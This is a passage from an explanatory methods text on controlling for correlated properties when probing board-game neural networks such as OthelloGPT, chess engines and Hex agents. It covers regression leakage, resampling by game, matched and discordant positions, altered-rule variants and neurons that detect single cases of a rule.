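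Regression produced the opposite bias. When Snoek and colleagues fitted it once to the whole dataset, performance fell below chance. The subtraction leaves the measurements less correlated with the target, over the whole dataset, than random data would be. A measurement that happens to correlate positively with the target in the training part therefore tends to correlate negatively in the test part, so the classifier learns the wrong sign. In simulated data with 1,000 measurements, no signal and a correlate identical to the target, the classifier got every case wrong. Fitting the regression on the training part alone, then applying it to the test part, removed the bias. Scores on the brain scans were then lower than without any control but still above chance. The 2019 journal version reports the same directions for both biases.

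These results only partly apply to board games. A corpus of games is much larger than 217 people, which should make the regression bias smaller, though fitting the regression inside the training part takes so little work that there is no reason to skip it. Discarding data is also less of a problem. *Confounds in neuroimaging* warns that matching men and women on strength would discard much of the data at both extremes, which reduces statistical power and narrows the range that the model learns from, but a chess researcher can often add more games. The discordant-position test also avoids the upward bias if the researcher draws positions at random within each cell of the two-by-two table, because this does not change how often the feature is active in that cell. However, overall accuracy on a balanced sample does not describe ordinary games, because balancing changes the mix of easy and hard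 positions.

Regression removes only linear relations. Subtracting the influence of "B2 holds an opposing disc" and "C3 holds my disc" therefore leaves a feature for the combination partly intact, and Snoek and colleagues note that a nonlinear classifier could exploit what remains. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) examine how the subtraction can even add information about the correlate. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* describes a probable case, in which predictions improved slightly after sex, age and education were removed, when they should have become worse. The paper concludes that the removal procedure had leaked information about these variables into the predictions, and that the risk is greatest with many measurements and correlates strongly related to the target. A researcher can check for this by replacing the activations with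 random numbers and repeating the entire analysis, which should then perform at chance.

Conditional probing seems the safest of these methods for the overall comparison when there is a named list of yes-or-no correlates, because it keeps every position and leaves the activations unchanged. Discordant positions are easier to interpret when there is one main rival correlate.

### Separate games, and resampling by game

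The games used for the final scores should play no part in choosing the feature, its cut-offs or its controls.

The training and test data have to be split by game. Consecutive positions share nearly all their pieces, so a random split by position would put near-copies of the training positions into the test set. NIMH's *MVPA 6*, a set of teaching slides on brain decoding, similarly recommends holding out whole scanner runs because measurements within a run are not independent. Rodrigues and Kang likewise kept the mazes in their training and test sets separate when they probed a maze-solving network. Different games of chess or Othello often share their opening moves, so the researcher should also drop test positions that occur in the training games.

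Dependence between positions also makes error margins too small. If an average game contributes $k$ positions and the correlation between positions from the same game is $\rho$, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent positions by a factor of about

$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

Discordant positions are especially prone to this because a queen can stand near the king for many moves without giving check. The rule feature with random errors had a Δ of 0.60, with a 95% margin of about ±0.05 if each group has 360 independent positions. If each group instead came from 45 games, with eight positions per game and a correlation of 0.5, the factor would be 4.5 and the margin about ±0.11.

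Resampling by game accounts for this without an estimate of $\rho$. The researcher draws as many games as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, and includes every position from each game drawn. The researcher then recomputes the scores for the rule and all its controls on these games and records the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval. Labels also need to be shuffled by game. Phipson and Smyth's formula assumes independent observations, and shuffling labels between single positions destroys the resemblance within games, so the shuffled scores vary too little and the real score looks more exceptional than it is. Moving the whole sequence of labels from one game to another of similar length preserves that resemblance.

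## Matched positions and altered rules in board games

Control properties relabel existing positions. A researcher can also keep the original label and construct positions so that those where a rule or pattern holds differ as little as possible from those where it does not. When a correlated property closely follows the rule, ordinary games contain few positions where the two disagree, but a program can generate as many as the rules of the game allow. Researchers have used versions of this method in Hex, Othello and chess, but how closely they matched the positions varied widely.

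### Scattered templates in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a hexagonal grid, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. Pieces never move or leave the board. Players learn to recognise small patterns called templates, many of which guarantee a connection. The simplest, the bridge, consists of two pieces of one colour and two empty cells that each touch both pieces. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player fills the other and completes the connection.

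Lovering and colleagues, in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, looked for nine such concepts in networks that play on a 9×9 board. The networks come from the AlphaZero method, in which a program learns by playing against itself and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards:

1. Place the template somewhere on an empty board.
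2. Add random opposing pieces.
3. For a negative example, keep the same piece statistics but scatter the template's pieces over random cells.

A probe that only counts pieces cannot tell the two kinds of board apart. The study then adds a control in the style of Hewitt and Liang. It rearranges the cells of every board in the same random way, keeps the labels, and trains new probes on the network's activations for the shuffled boards. Selectivity is the difference in accuracy between the original and new probes.

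A linear probe on the raw board should do equally well in both conditions, because it can rearrange its weights to match the rearranged cells. Any selectivity must therefore come from how the network processes the real geometry of the board. Selectivity was high when the template was already connected to the edges, so that using it wins the game, and slightly lower when it was not. Two patterns involving ladders, which are runs of forced moves, had low selectivity because probes detected them easily in both conditions. Lovering and colleagues suggest that these patterns have fewer possible configurations because they occur along the edges.

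Neither scattering the pieces nor shuffling the cells distinguishes a bridge from two pieces of the same colour that are merely close together. On a hexagonal grid, at most 18 cells lie within two steps of a given cell. If one piece of a scattered bridge is in place and the other lands at random on one of the remaining 80 cells, the pieces are within two steps of each other in at most 22.5% of cases. A feature for "my two pieces are within two steps of each other" would therefore be active on every bridge and inactive on at least 77.5% of the negatives. With equal numbers of bridges and negatives, its accuracy would be about 89%. The feature would also show selectivity, because shuffling the cells destroys closeness along with the bridge.

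Boards with two pieces two steps apart in a straight line would be better negatives, because they would match the bridge boards on distance as well as on piece counts. Of the 12 cells exactly two steps from a piece, six form a bridge with it. The other six lie in a straight line with it and share only one neighbouring cell with it, so the opponent can cut the connection with a single move.

Lovering and colleagues built separate behavioural tests of whether the program can use the concepts, with 100 boards per concept. On each board, the opponent attacks the template, and the program loses unless it gives the right reply. By the end of training, the program used all seven concepts that help a player connect, but it still wasted moves in 25% of the tests for two further concepts, which concern cells that are not worth filling. The tests need the threat of a loss because the program does not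 favour quick wins. When the researchers left the opponent's chain unconnected, the pass rate fell because the program often took a longer route to victory.

The paper acknowledges that these tests introduce another correlate. In every forced board, the right move also stops an opponent who is about to win, so a program could pass by recognising that danger instead of the template. The tests also cannot show that the program uses what the probes found. Performance on them began to improve before probe accuracy did, and the program passed them earlier in training with search than with the network alone. The study has no experiment linking a failure to recognise a concept on a particular board to a failure to use it there.

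### One flipped disc and a matched legal move

Cao and colleagues construct much closer pairs in Othello. They compare each move that flips exactly one disc with another legal move from the same position that does not flip that disc. The two inputs share every earlier move, so they match on the board before the move, the move index, the player and the player who moves next.

In a stricter version, the control move and every disc it flips must also stay off the row, column and diagonals that pass through the flipped disc. Of 4,000 moves that flipped a single disc, 3,194 had a strict control. The study samples 1,000 of these, balanced by move index, and reads the colour of the disc from the activations after each move.

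For the reading, it uses a tensor product probe, a type that Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) applied to OthelloGPT in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. The probe has one vector for each square and one for each colour, and the activations determine how the two combine into a score. It has 56,582 parameters, slightly more than half as many as an ordinary linear probe for the whole board, and its accuracy is almost the same (99.2% versus 99.4%).

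The score for "mine" minus the score for "yours" differed by 13.98 logits between the real move and its control, with a 95% interval of 13.86 to 14.10. A logit is a unit of log odds, so the choice of move changed the probe's odds of "mine" against "yours" by a factor of about 1.2 million. The size of this difference depends on the scale of the probe's weights, so it is a poor measure of how strongly the network uses the information.

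Comparing the results of two possible moves isolates the effect of flipping a disc from the effect of the change of turn. Comparing the board before and after one move would have been misleading here, because the labels are relative to the player whose turn it is. Suppose Black flips a white disc. The disc is "yours" before the move, when it is White's disc on Black's turn, and still "yours" afterwards, when it is Black's disc on White's turn. Every disc that Black leaves alone changes its label. With the control move, the white disc stays white and becomes "mine" on White's turn.

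Strict matching leaves one correlate, adjacency, uncontrolled. When a move flips a single disc, that disc is directly beside the new one. A strict control move can never be beside that disc, because all eight neighbouring squares lie on the excluded lines. A network that recoloured every opposing disc next to the new one, flanked or not, would show the same kind of gap. The probe's 99.2% accuracy in ordinary games makes this explanation unlikely, because such a network would also get many other discs wrong, but the matched pairs alone do not rule it out. A better control for this purpose is a legal move that touches the disc without flanking it, which the looser version permits and the strict version forbids.

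The board probe had also been trained on most of the games the pairs came from, so Cao and colleagues present the result as a description of the activations rather than a test of generalisation. They did not intervene on the network in this experiment. The same pairs could help test individual components, such as the neurons that *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* connects to parts of the flanking rule.

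### Legality probes and the choice of square

The legality probes in the same study use a related design. The researchers take 800 games and make several versions of each position. One ends with the move actually played. Each of the others ends with an illegal move, chosen at random from those that break a given rule: a disc on an occupied square, a disc on an empty square that flanks nothing, or a disc where only the opponent could flank. The versions differ only in the final move, which is one token.

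The probes use the network's activations after it has processed this last move. On held-out games, a probe that classified moves as legal or illegal had an accuracy of 89.0% and an AUROC of 0.942. A second probe, which also had to identify the broken rule, had an accuracy of 77.6% across four equally common classes.

A general signal for an unexpected move might explain the first result, because the network gives illegal moves very little probability, but it cannot fully explain the second. A probe given only a yes-or-no signal of this kind could identify all the legal moves but would have to guess among three kinds of illegal move, so its accuracy would be at most 50%.

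The versions of a position differ in square as well as class, although Cao and colleagues write that only the class varies. The last token names the square, and some squares are much more likely to be legal than others at a given point in the game.

White's first reply is an extreme case. The central discs in these games have the opposite colours to those in the earlier examples from the opening position, so Black has opened with C4, D3, E6 or F5. The four centre squares are missing from the network's vocabulary, so the only occupied square it can receive as a move is the one Black has just taken. White's legal replies after C4 or D3 are C3, C5 and E3, and after E6 or F5 they are D6, F4 and F6. No square appears in both groups:

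| Class of move at White's first reply | Squares that can occur |
|---|---|
| Disc on an occupied square | C4, D3, E6, F5 |
| Legal move | C3, C5, D6, E3, F4, F6 |

A list of ten squares is therefore enough to separate the two classes perfectly at this move, without any information about the board. The separation becomes less exact as the game goes on, but it probably does not disappear. Every new disc must touch an existing one, so squares near the centre tend to fill early and corners late.

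As a check, the study scores one legal move against a second legal move from the same position and gets an AUROC of 0.4875, with an interval that includes 0.5. This shows that the probe is not simply detecting that the original move was replaced. The check cannot show how much a probe gains from knowing which squares tend to be legal, because both moves are legal and so come from the same set of squares.

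No pair of inputs can fix the problem completely, because two inputs with the same earlier moves and the same last move are the same input and have the same label. The researcher can match the earlier moves and let the square vary, as in this study, or do the reverse. Across a whole sample, though, the researcher can balance both by choosing illegal moves so that, at each move index, each square is equally common across the classes, and by leaving out cases like White's first reply, where the classes do not overlap.

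The paper doesn't report a simpler baseline, a table of how often each square is a legal move at each move number. This table would show what a probe can achieve from the square and move number alone. It would have 3,480 entries, for 60 playable squares and 58 move numbers, and the binary probe's training set has about 16 examples for each. The software that labels the moves could easily supply more.

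Another remedy, which needs almost no extra work, is to test a separate probe for each playable square on new games. Cao and colleagues already fitted such probes, but they fitted them on all the data and used them only to draw a map of directions. Each probe holds the square fixed, so only the move number and the earlier moves vary. The probes' accuracy on new games would therefore be better evidence about legality than the pooled figure of 0.942.

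The four-way probe's errors do not establish whether the feature encodes a rule or a correlated board property. The probe does worst on discs placed on occupied squares, with an F1 of 0.64, although this violation takes the least computation to detect because the square's name already appears in the list of moves. One possible reason is that the probe reads the activations after the move, when the square is occupied whether or not the move was legal.

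The study's final detector needs no labels for training. It measures the distance between the activations at consecutive moves and compares it with the average for legal games at the same move index. Illegal moves tend to produce shorter distances. The AUROC was about 0.68 overall, 0.76 for discs that flank nothing and 0.60 for discs placed on occupied squares. The overall AUROC rose to about 0.75 when the distance was measured in the latents of the best of eight autoencoders.

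The autoencoders had to be comparable for this last figure to mean much. At their default settings, the number of active latents per position ranged from 32.5 to 1,808, so sparsity could have explained a difference between designs. The researchers therefore chose versions with 184 to 260 active latents. They controlled for move index and sparsity but again did not match the square, which could affect the length of a step.

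### Facts about a chess position that change together

In Othello, researchers can replace one move and keep all the moves before it. In chess, they often want to change a single fact about the position, which the rules may not allow. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* when they trained linear probes for human chess concepts on AlphaZero's network.

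Their study already used several controls. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the data so that half the positions were positive. They also trained probes on the network's input, to see what its layers added, and trained others to predict random numbers instead of a concept. They still warn that even a probe that does well on new positions might be detecting a property that merely accompanies the concept.

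Changing a concept on the board to see whether the feature follows can fail as a test, because the same change can alter other concepts. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a pinned queen. Suppose a white rook on e1 attacks a black queen on e5, with the black king behind it on e8 and no other pieces between the rook and the king. It is Black's turn. If the researcher moves the queen off the line, White can no longer capture it, but the rook now gives check. In McGrath and colleagues' terms, setting "can capture queen" to false sets "in check" to true, and many other concepts change as well.

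The example is slightly overstated, because there are other ways to protect the queen. Placing a black pawn on e3 to block the rook, or removing the rook, would protect her without causing check, though either would change the material balance. A researcher can often choose which other facts change but can seldom keep them all fixed, so it would make sense to use several alterations with different side effects. If a feature becomes inactive when the queen moves, when a pawn blocks the rook and when the rook is removed, then neither check nor material balance alone is a good explanation.

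McGrath and colleagues show how a probe's errors can reveal that it relies on a correlated property. They trained a probe to predict the overall score that the chess program Stockfish gives a position, then examined the test positions with the largest errors. In all 12 of these positions where the probe scored White higher than Stockfish did, White could capture the black queen. The probe seems to have relied partly on whether a queen was open to capture. That cue works well in most positions but not halfway through an exchange of queens, when one side is about to recapture.

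Another approach uses a second network to decide which alterations count as small. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) investigates whether the chess network Leela looks ahead to future moves. The researchers generated many random alterations of a position, each affecting only one square or piece. They kept those that greatly changed Leela's preferred move but hardly changed the output of a smaller, weaker version of Leela. The original and altered positions are therefore roughly matched on whatever simple cues the weaker network uses. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the analysis to longer sequences of moves and requires every altered position to be valid under the rules of chess.

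This kind of matching does not require a list of correlates, which helps when the shallow cues are unknown. However, it also leaves unclear which cues have been matched. The two positions can still differ in a cue that Leela uses and the weaker network does not, and that cue may be simple and involve no look-ahead.

Researchers can also break many correlations at once by changing the starting position. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back rank but keeps the rules of chess, so a rook on a1, for example, is no longer a sign that the game has just begun. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) uses 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six strategic concepts, to test whether probes depend on memorised openings. Experts chose positions that clearly show the concept and match the complexity of the ordinary chess positions in the study.

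In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter chess network and found that it consistently chose valid moves in situations very different from its training data. This is behavioural evidence that the network follows rules, since one that relied only on properties typical of ordinary games should have failed more often. The result does not identify a feature that encodes any particular rule, because it concerns only the network's output.

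### The same moves under different rules

Chess960 keeps the rules and changes the boards. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla and colleagues do roughly the opposite. They define a game by its starting board, a rule for which moves are legal and a rule for what happens after a move. They then change these parts, or the names of the squares:

| Game | Starting board | Legal moves | Effect of a move | Names of squares |
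|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Four central discs | Must flank | All flanked discs change colour | Standard |
| NoMidFlip | Same as Classic | Same as Classic | Only the two outermost flanked discs in a line change colour | Standard |
| DelFlank | Spread out | Next to at least one of the player's own discs | Flanked discs disappear | Standard |
| Iago | Same as Classic | Same as Classic | Same as Classic | Scrambled |

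NoMidFlip is the best matched of these because it differs from Classic in only one rule. The two games are the same until a move flanks three or more discs in a line. DelFlank turns a kind of adjacency into the rule for legal moves, but it also changes the starting board and the effect of a move, so a difference between Classic and DelFlank could come from any of these three changes.

Chawla and colleagues trained transformers on single games and on equal mixtures of two. They fitted separate board-state probes for each game in a mixture and compared the probes' directions. For Classic and NoMidFlip, the average cosine similarity was about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For Classic and DelFlank, it was about 0.67, and rotating one set of directions to fit the other raised it above 0.90 in most layers. For Classic and Iago, the rotation raised it from 0.03 to 0.98.

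Rotation makes almost any two sets of directions look more alike, so the researchers applied the same procedure to shuffled probe weights as a control. The shuffled weights had a similarity of about 0.68, compared with above 0.90 for the real ones. Because the probes were so similar, the researchers could also use a Classic probe to edit the board state during a NoMidFlip or DelFlank game, and the network's predicted moves changed almost as accurately as with the probe made for that game.

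A feature that stays the same when the rule changes is unlikely to encode the rule. The transfer of probes therefore supports the view that "this square is mine" is a feature of the board, which the network can use under several rules. It does not show whether there is a separate feature for flanking, because Classic and NoMidFlip have the same condition for legal moves, so even a perfect flanking feature should transfer between them. Testing for such a feature would require a variant that changed only which moves are legal and kept the starting board and the effect of a move the same.

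The mixed networks also allow comparisons that ordinary Othello does not. Many move sequences are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards, and sometimes to different legal moves, so the rule can differ while the input stays the same. But a single network produces only one set of activations for each input, so an ambiguous sequence alone cannot show how a feature behaves under each rule. The researcher has to either add a move that reveals which game is being played, which changes the input, or change the activations directly.

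Chawla and colleagues trained probes to estimate which game had produced a sequence. As a baseline, they trained another probe on only the moves and their move numbers. The probes on layers 1 to 4 were no better than this baseline, while those on layers 5 to 8 were about 90% accurate. A similar comparison would help with the OthelloGPT legality probes.

The researchers traced the information about which game was being played to a small group of components in layers 4 and 5. One is an attention head, a part that copies information from earlier tokens. Removing its output lowered the probe's margin for the correct game by 1.77, compared with 0.17 for the next most important head in that layer. They then pushed the whole group's activations towards one game or the other on ambiguous sequences. Among moves legal in only one of the games, Classic moves initially received 48% of the probability.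 That share rose to 68% when they pushed towards Classic and fell to 1% when they pushed towards NoMidFlip.

As a control, they repeated the intervention on the runner-up head, using a direction learned for that head, and the share did not change. This shows that not every head in layer 5 can redirect the network. But the two heads are poorly matched, because the control head had about a tenth of the first head's effect on the game probe, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen with another component that was equally informative about the game.

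The layer-4 component in this group seems to mark the squares on which the two games disagree. For each square, the researchers took the direction that separates its true state from its state in the other game, and measured the component's output along that direction. The output averaged 2.16 where the games disagreed and close to zero elsewhere. Across squares, its size correlated with the probability of disagreement at 0.975.

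These two figures may partly result from the method. If the direction is the difference between the probe vectors for the two states, it is zero wherever the states agree, so the output along it must also be zero there. Averaging over many positions would then also produce a correlation with how often the states disagree. The positive output on the squares where they disagree and the effect of the intervention are better evidence that the component carries information about the rules.

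When the rules differ more, as they do between DelFlank and Classic, sequences legal in both games quickly become rare. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to still be legal as Classic games at move 5, about 19 at move 10 and fewer than about one after move 12. On these shared sequences, the layer-5 probe is about 67% accurate for the DelFlank board and 99% for the Classic board. The mixed network evidently processes them as Classic games, so a researcher who used them to compare the two rules would mostly be studying how the network handles Classic.

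The study has other limits. The researchers trained each network only once, with a single architecture, and used only equal mixtures of two games.

### Two hidden rules for the same board

In the Game of Hidden Rules, a player sees objects of various shapes and colours and puts them one at a time into four buckets. A hidden rule determines which bucket accepts which object. The player cannot infer the rule from the board and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two such rules and studied it with an autoencoder. The last column of the table shows an invented third rule that was not in the study.

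| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 | Bucket under an invented rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The same board can occur under either rule, so the network cannot infer from the board alone which rule applies. It has to try a move and use the feedback. In the examples that Tan and colleagues show, it starts with a move that fits rule 2 and switches to rule 1 if the environment rejects that move. Its weights were fixed during these games, so the switch must depend on the record of earlier attempts in its input.

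To score the autoencoder, the researchers selected latents that were at least 80% precise for a concept and measured recall as how often at least one of them was active when the concept held. Recall was 1.00 for the four buckets and averaged 0.785 for the four shapes. Combining many latents also combines their false alarms. Although each latent was at least 80% precise, the network was choosing a given bucket only 51% of the time when any latent in that bucket's group was active. A detector that is always active would also have a recall of 1.00, and it would be right about 25% of the time if the four buckets are about equally common.

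The training method may also have contributed to the match, because the autoencoder had to predict the network's choice of action as well as rebuild its activations, which encourages latents that follow actions. An autoencoder trained without the action-prediction task would show how much of the match came from the network's own representation.

Shapes and buckets are parts of an action, not rules, but some individual latents come closer to encoding a rule. One is active when the network puts a circle in bucket 1 at the start of a game, which is correct under rule 2 and wrong under rule 1. Another is active when the network successfully puts a square in bucket 2, as rule 1 requires. Tan and colleagues based their description of each latent on the 64 decisions where it was most active, so its weaker activity could correspond to something else.

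The first of these latents could encode the network's current guess that rule 2 applies, or only the action "circle to bucket 1". It does not simply encode the true rule, since its moves succeed only about half the time. The guess and the action can't be separated with these rules because rules 1 and 2 disagree about every shape. Each correct pairing of a shape with a bucket therefore belongs to exactly one rule, and the action always identifies which rule the network is following.

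Tan and colleagues therefore restrict their strongest conclusion to the two-rule setting. A third rule that shared some pairings with the others would provide the missing cases. Under a hypothetical rule 3, squares would go into bucket 2, as in rule 1, and circles into bucket 1, as in rule 2. Once feedback had shown that rule 3 applied, a latent for the action "square to bucket 2" should still be active when the network made that move, but a latent for rule 1 should not.

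## Features that respond to only one case of a rule

The scoring methods so far treat a rule as a single yes-or-no variable. But many rules are lists of cases, and a network may use a separate feature for each case. Each of these features matches the whole rule poorly, even though it helps the network apply the rule.

Flanking in Othello is a rule of this kind. A disc on A1 can flank along the row, the column or the diagonal, and the run of opposing discs can be one to six discs long, which makes 18 patterns. The 60 playable squares have 960 patterns in total, or 16 each on average. A1 is a legal move if

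(A1 empty AND A2 yours AND A3 mine) OR (A1 empty AND B2 yours AND C3 mine) OR ...

and so on through all 18 patterns.

In the constructed example with 10,000 positions, the rule holds at 1,000. Suppose one case of the rule accounts for 300 of these, spread evenly over positions with and without the correlate, and a feature is active at exactly those 300.

| Feature follows | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC | Active where only the rule holds | Active where only the correlate holds |
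|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correlate | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0 of 360 | 360 of 360 |
| One case of the rule | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 108 of 360 | 0 of 360 |

The correlate has the higher F1 and AUROC, so a search for the best latent by either metric would choose it over the case feature, which never fires when the rule does not hold. The case feature does better on precision and on the discordant positions. A researcher who finds high precision with low recall should therefore check which positions the feature misses before rejecting it.

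### Decision trees for OthelloGPT's neurons

Each layer of OthelloGPT contains a block of 2,048 neurons. Singh and colleagues, in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for a logical description of what activates each one:

1. Over 6,000 games, record each neuron's activity together with 320 yes-or-no facts: whether each square is mine, yours or empty, whether the last move was played there, and whether that move flipped the disc there.
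2. Fit a decision tree to each neuron. The tree asks at most four yes-or-no questions in sequence and predicts the neuron's activity from the answers.
3. Divide the tree's endpoints into high and low activity. Each path to a high endpoint is an AND of its answers, and the OR of these paths describes the neuron.
4. To find the neurons for a pattern such as "A1 empty, B2 yours, C3 mine", list those whose description is true when the pattern holds.

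In layer 5 (counting from 0), the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). Neurons with good descriptions were concentrated in layers 5 and 6, which earlier work had linked to the prediction of legal moves. Two simpler methods, a weighted sum of a few facts and an older rule-learning algorithm, did worse.

In this study, a neuron is "rule-based" if it follows a short logical formula, such as being active whenever B2 is yours, even if that formula is not part of any rule of Othello. A tree might also use a fact that merely correlates with the neuron's real input. Singh and colleagues partly checked for this by comparing each neuron's input weights with the directions of board-state probes, which indicates which squares the neuron takes input from. The trees' facts matched these squares better than the other methods' facts did.

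A flanking pattern with a run of $k$ opposing discs has $k+2$ conditions, so a tree limited to four questions cannot fully describe a run of three or more. This affects 428 of the 960 patterns, although long runs are presumably rarer in play than short ones. Some of the neurons that the trees failed to explain may detect these longer runs.

### Removing the neurons for one line

To test the descriptions, Singh and colleagues replaced the well-described neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead set the same neurons to zero or to their average activity, its performance dropped sharply, most in layers 5 and 6.

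Their second experiment tested single patterns. For each of the 60 squares, they chose two three-square patterns that make that square a legal move, one on a diagonal and one on a row or column. They randomly made one the target and the other the control. Both patterns were the same distance from the centre of the board, so that their location would not explain a difference. They then set the target pattern's neurons to zero in positions with only the target pattern and in positions with only the control pattern.

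The table gives the effect on the score (logit) and probability of the legal move. The last three rows show how often the move's probability fell below a given fraction of its original value.

| Effect on the legal move | Target, 60 squares | Control, 60 squares | Target, 48 squares | Control, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit | 1.612 | 0.723 | 1.854 | 0.682 |
| Fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
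| Below 10% of original | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Below 5% of original | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Below 1% of original | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The abstract describes the effect as roughly 5 to 10 times stronger for target patterns. That ratio holds only for the two strictest measures on 48 squares. Over all 60 squares, the ratio is between 1.8 and 3.9, depending on the measure. The researchers left out the 12 squares around the centre after seeing weak results there, so the figures for all 60 are safer. The network's accuracy on legal moves fell only from 99.996% to 99.4% in the target condition, partly because a weakened legal move usually still scores higher than the illegal ones. In one example, the logit for D1 fell from 8.56 to 4.05, still above the roughly 2.19 for illegal moves.

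Even on the 48 squares, the move kept more than 10% of its original probability in about two thirds of the target positions. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms for predicting these moves. In some positions, the move may also have been legal through a third pattern, since the filter as they describe it excludes only the other member of the pair.

The control is a good test of whether the neurons matter more for one line than for another, because the output is the same square in both conditions, but it can't show that they detect flanking, because the control pattern flanks too. For example, a neuron might be active whenever A1 is empty and B2 is yours, whatever is on C3. This condition holds in the pattern "A1 empty, B2 yours, C3 mine", so the search would include the neuron among the target neurons. It would be active in every target position but only some control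 positions, and removing it could produce the same kind of gap.

### The "bag of heuristics" account

A 2024 account of OthelloGPT as a "bag of heuristics", which Singh and colleagues extend, contains better evidence on this point. It treats each neuron as a yes-or-no detector and reports 610 that each identified a group of flanking patterns with an F1 above 0.99 across 60,000 boards. A neuron that ignored C3 could hardly score so well, because it would also be active on many boards without flanking. In layers 4 to 6, the neurons above this threshold that detected patterns for a single square covered 75.2% of all patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6% with all neurons and a threshold of 0.9.

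Base rates could have distorted these figures. Some neurons are active at every move of every game, and because some move is almost always legal, they appear to detect the union of all flanking patterns almost perfectly. The researchers excluded these neurons by counting only those whose patterns all make the same square legal.

The account is named for the many local shortcuts the researchers found. One neuron in layer 1 is active when A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". It does this even when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct it. The same rule does not apply when the pattern is shifted to other squares. Other neurons respond mainly to move number. In the middle layers, illegal moves to empty squares next to a disc score higher than other illegal moves, which suggests that the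 network uses adjacency as a rough first filter.

Neither study settles whether OthelloGPT has a single general rule for flanking. The 2024 researchers' best guess was that the network uses a bag of independent heuristics, but they said that a more compact algorithm might exist alongside it. Local detectors are weak evidence against a general rule, because even a perfect implementation of flanking would probably need separate detectors for different squares and lines. The network has only eight layers and cannot loop over the squares as an ordinary program would, so it has to check them in parallel.

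The irregularities are better evidence for heuristics. A general rule should work the same way wherever a pattern appears, and the layer-1 neuron does not. However, that neuron helps update the board, whereas the detectors in layers 4 to 6 use the board to find legal moves and might be much more systematic.

### Check from above, from the side or by a knight

Something similar happens in chess. Kutasov and Steinberg examined 30 latents in the chess network that Karvonen and colleagues' criteria had identified as perfect detectors of "the player to move is in check". Many of them are active for only some kinds of check:

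| Latent | Kind of check |
|---|---|
| 614 and 2381 | A rook or queen attacks from above the king |
| 2794 | A bishop or queen attacks from the top left |
| 3168 | A rook or queen attacks from the side |
| 3911 | A knight attacks |

The board reconstruction metric uses precision as its criterion, so a latent that misses most checks can still count as a perfect detector. Kutasov and Steinberg confirm that many of the latents activate only in check but miss many checks.

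Almost all of the latents in the table were also strongly active on some boards that did not fit their descriptions, and many of the other latents had no simple explanation. The researchers based each description on the boards where the latent was most active, so weaker activity could follow a different pattern. They also say the project was five days of work and warn that it may contain bugs.

The researchers tested whether the network uses these latents by setting all 30 to 30% of their maximum activity. In positions without check, the logit for a king move rose from about zero to by far the highest. This is good evidence that the group affects how the network responds to check. It does not show that the latent for attacks from above leads to moves that answer such an attack, and the researchers leave that question for future work.

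Chess notation marks every check with "+", so ordinary games cannot show whether a latent responds to the check or to the symbol. When Kutasov and Steinberg deleted the "+" before White's move, the 30 latents were almost never active, although White was still in check. The network can work out the check without the symbol, because it correctly predicts a coming "+" about 97% of the time. After the deletion, the share of its moves that were legal fell from nearly 100% to about 60%, which is still higher than Kutasov and Steinberg would expect if the network did not account for the check.

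The latents therefore seem to depend on the symbol as well as on the kind of attack, and some other part of the network must also track check. However, deleting the symbol produces text unlike the training games, which might itself stop the latents from activating.

The move notation could also explain part of the division into cases. A knight's check normally follows a move written like "Nd4+", so latent 3911 might respond to an "N" and a "+" in the last move. When a knight moves and uncovers a check from a bishop, rook or queen behind it, the notation is the same, but the knight is not the attacker. These discovered checks would make better controls for latent 3911 than positions without check.

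### When the control is part of the rule

A test of a case feature can also fail because of overmatching, when the control is so close to the rule that it hides part of a real effect. Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009) give a medical example in *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies*, using data on about 10 million US births. Babies of mothers who smoked were 2.49 times as likely to die within 28 days as other babies. After adjustment for birth weight, the figure fell to 2.03. If smoking harms babies partly by slowing their growth, and birth weight reflects that growth, the adjustment removes part of the harm being measured. Schisterman and colleagues say the data are consistent with this explanation, though an unmeasured cause of both low birth weight and death complicates the interpretation.

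Matching can hide an effect completely. Earlier studies of nuclear workers had linked radiation dose to leukaemia, but a matched study at the Sellafield reprocessing plant contradicted them. In *Removal of radiation dose response effects*, Marsh, Hutton and Binks (2002) examined how the matching factors were related to dose and concluded that overmatching was the likely cause of the discrepancy. Comparing workers who have leukaemia only with workers who received similar doses cannot show the effect of dose.

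In a board game, the relation is one of definition, so it is easier to spot. Take a feature that is active exactly when a disc on A1 would flank along the diagonal through B2 and C3. Two kinds of control would wrongly count against it:

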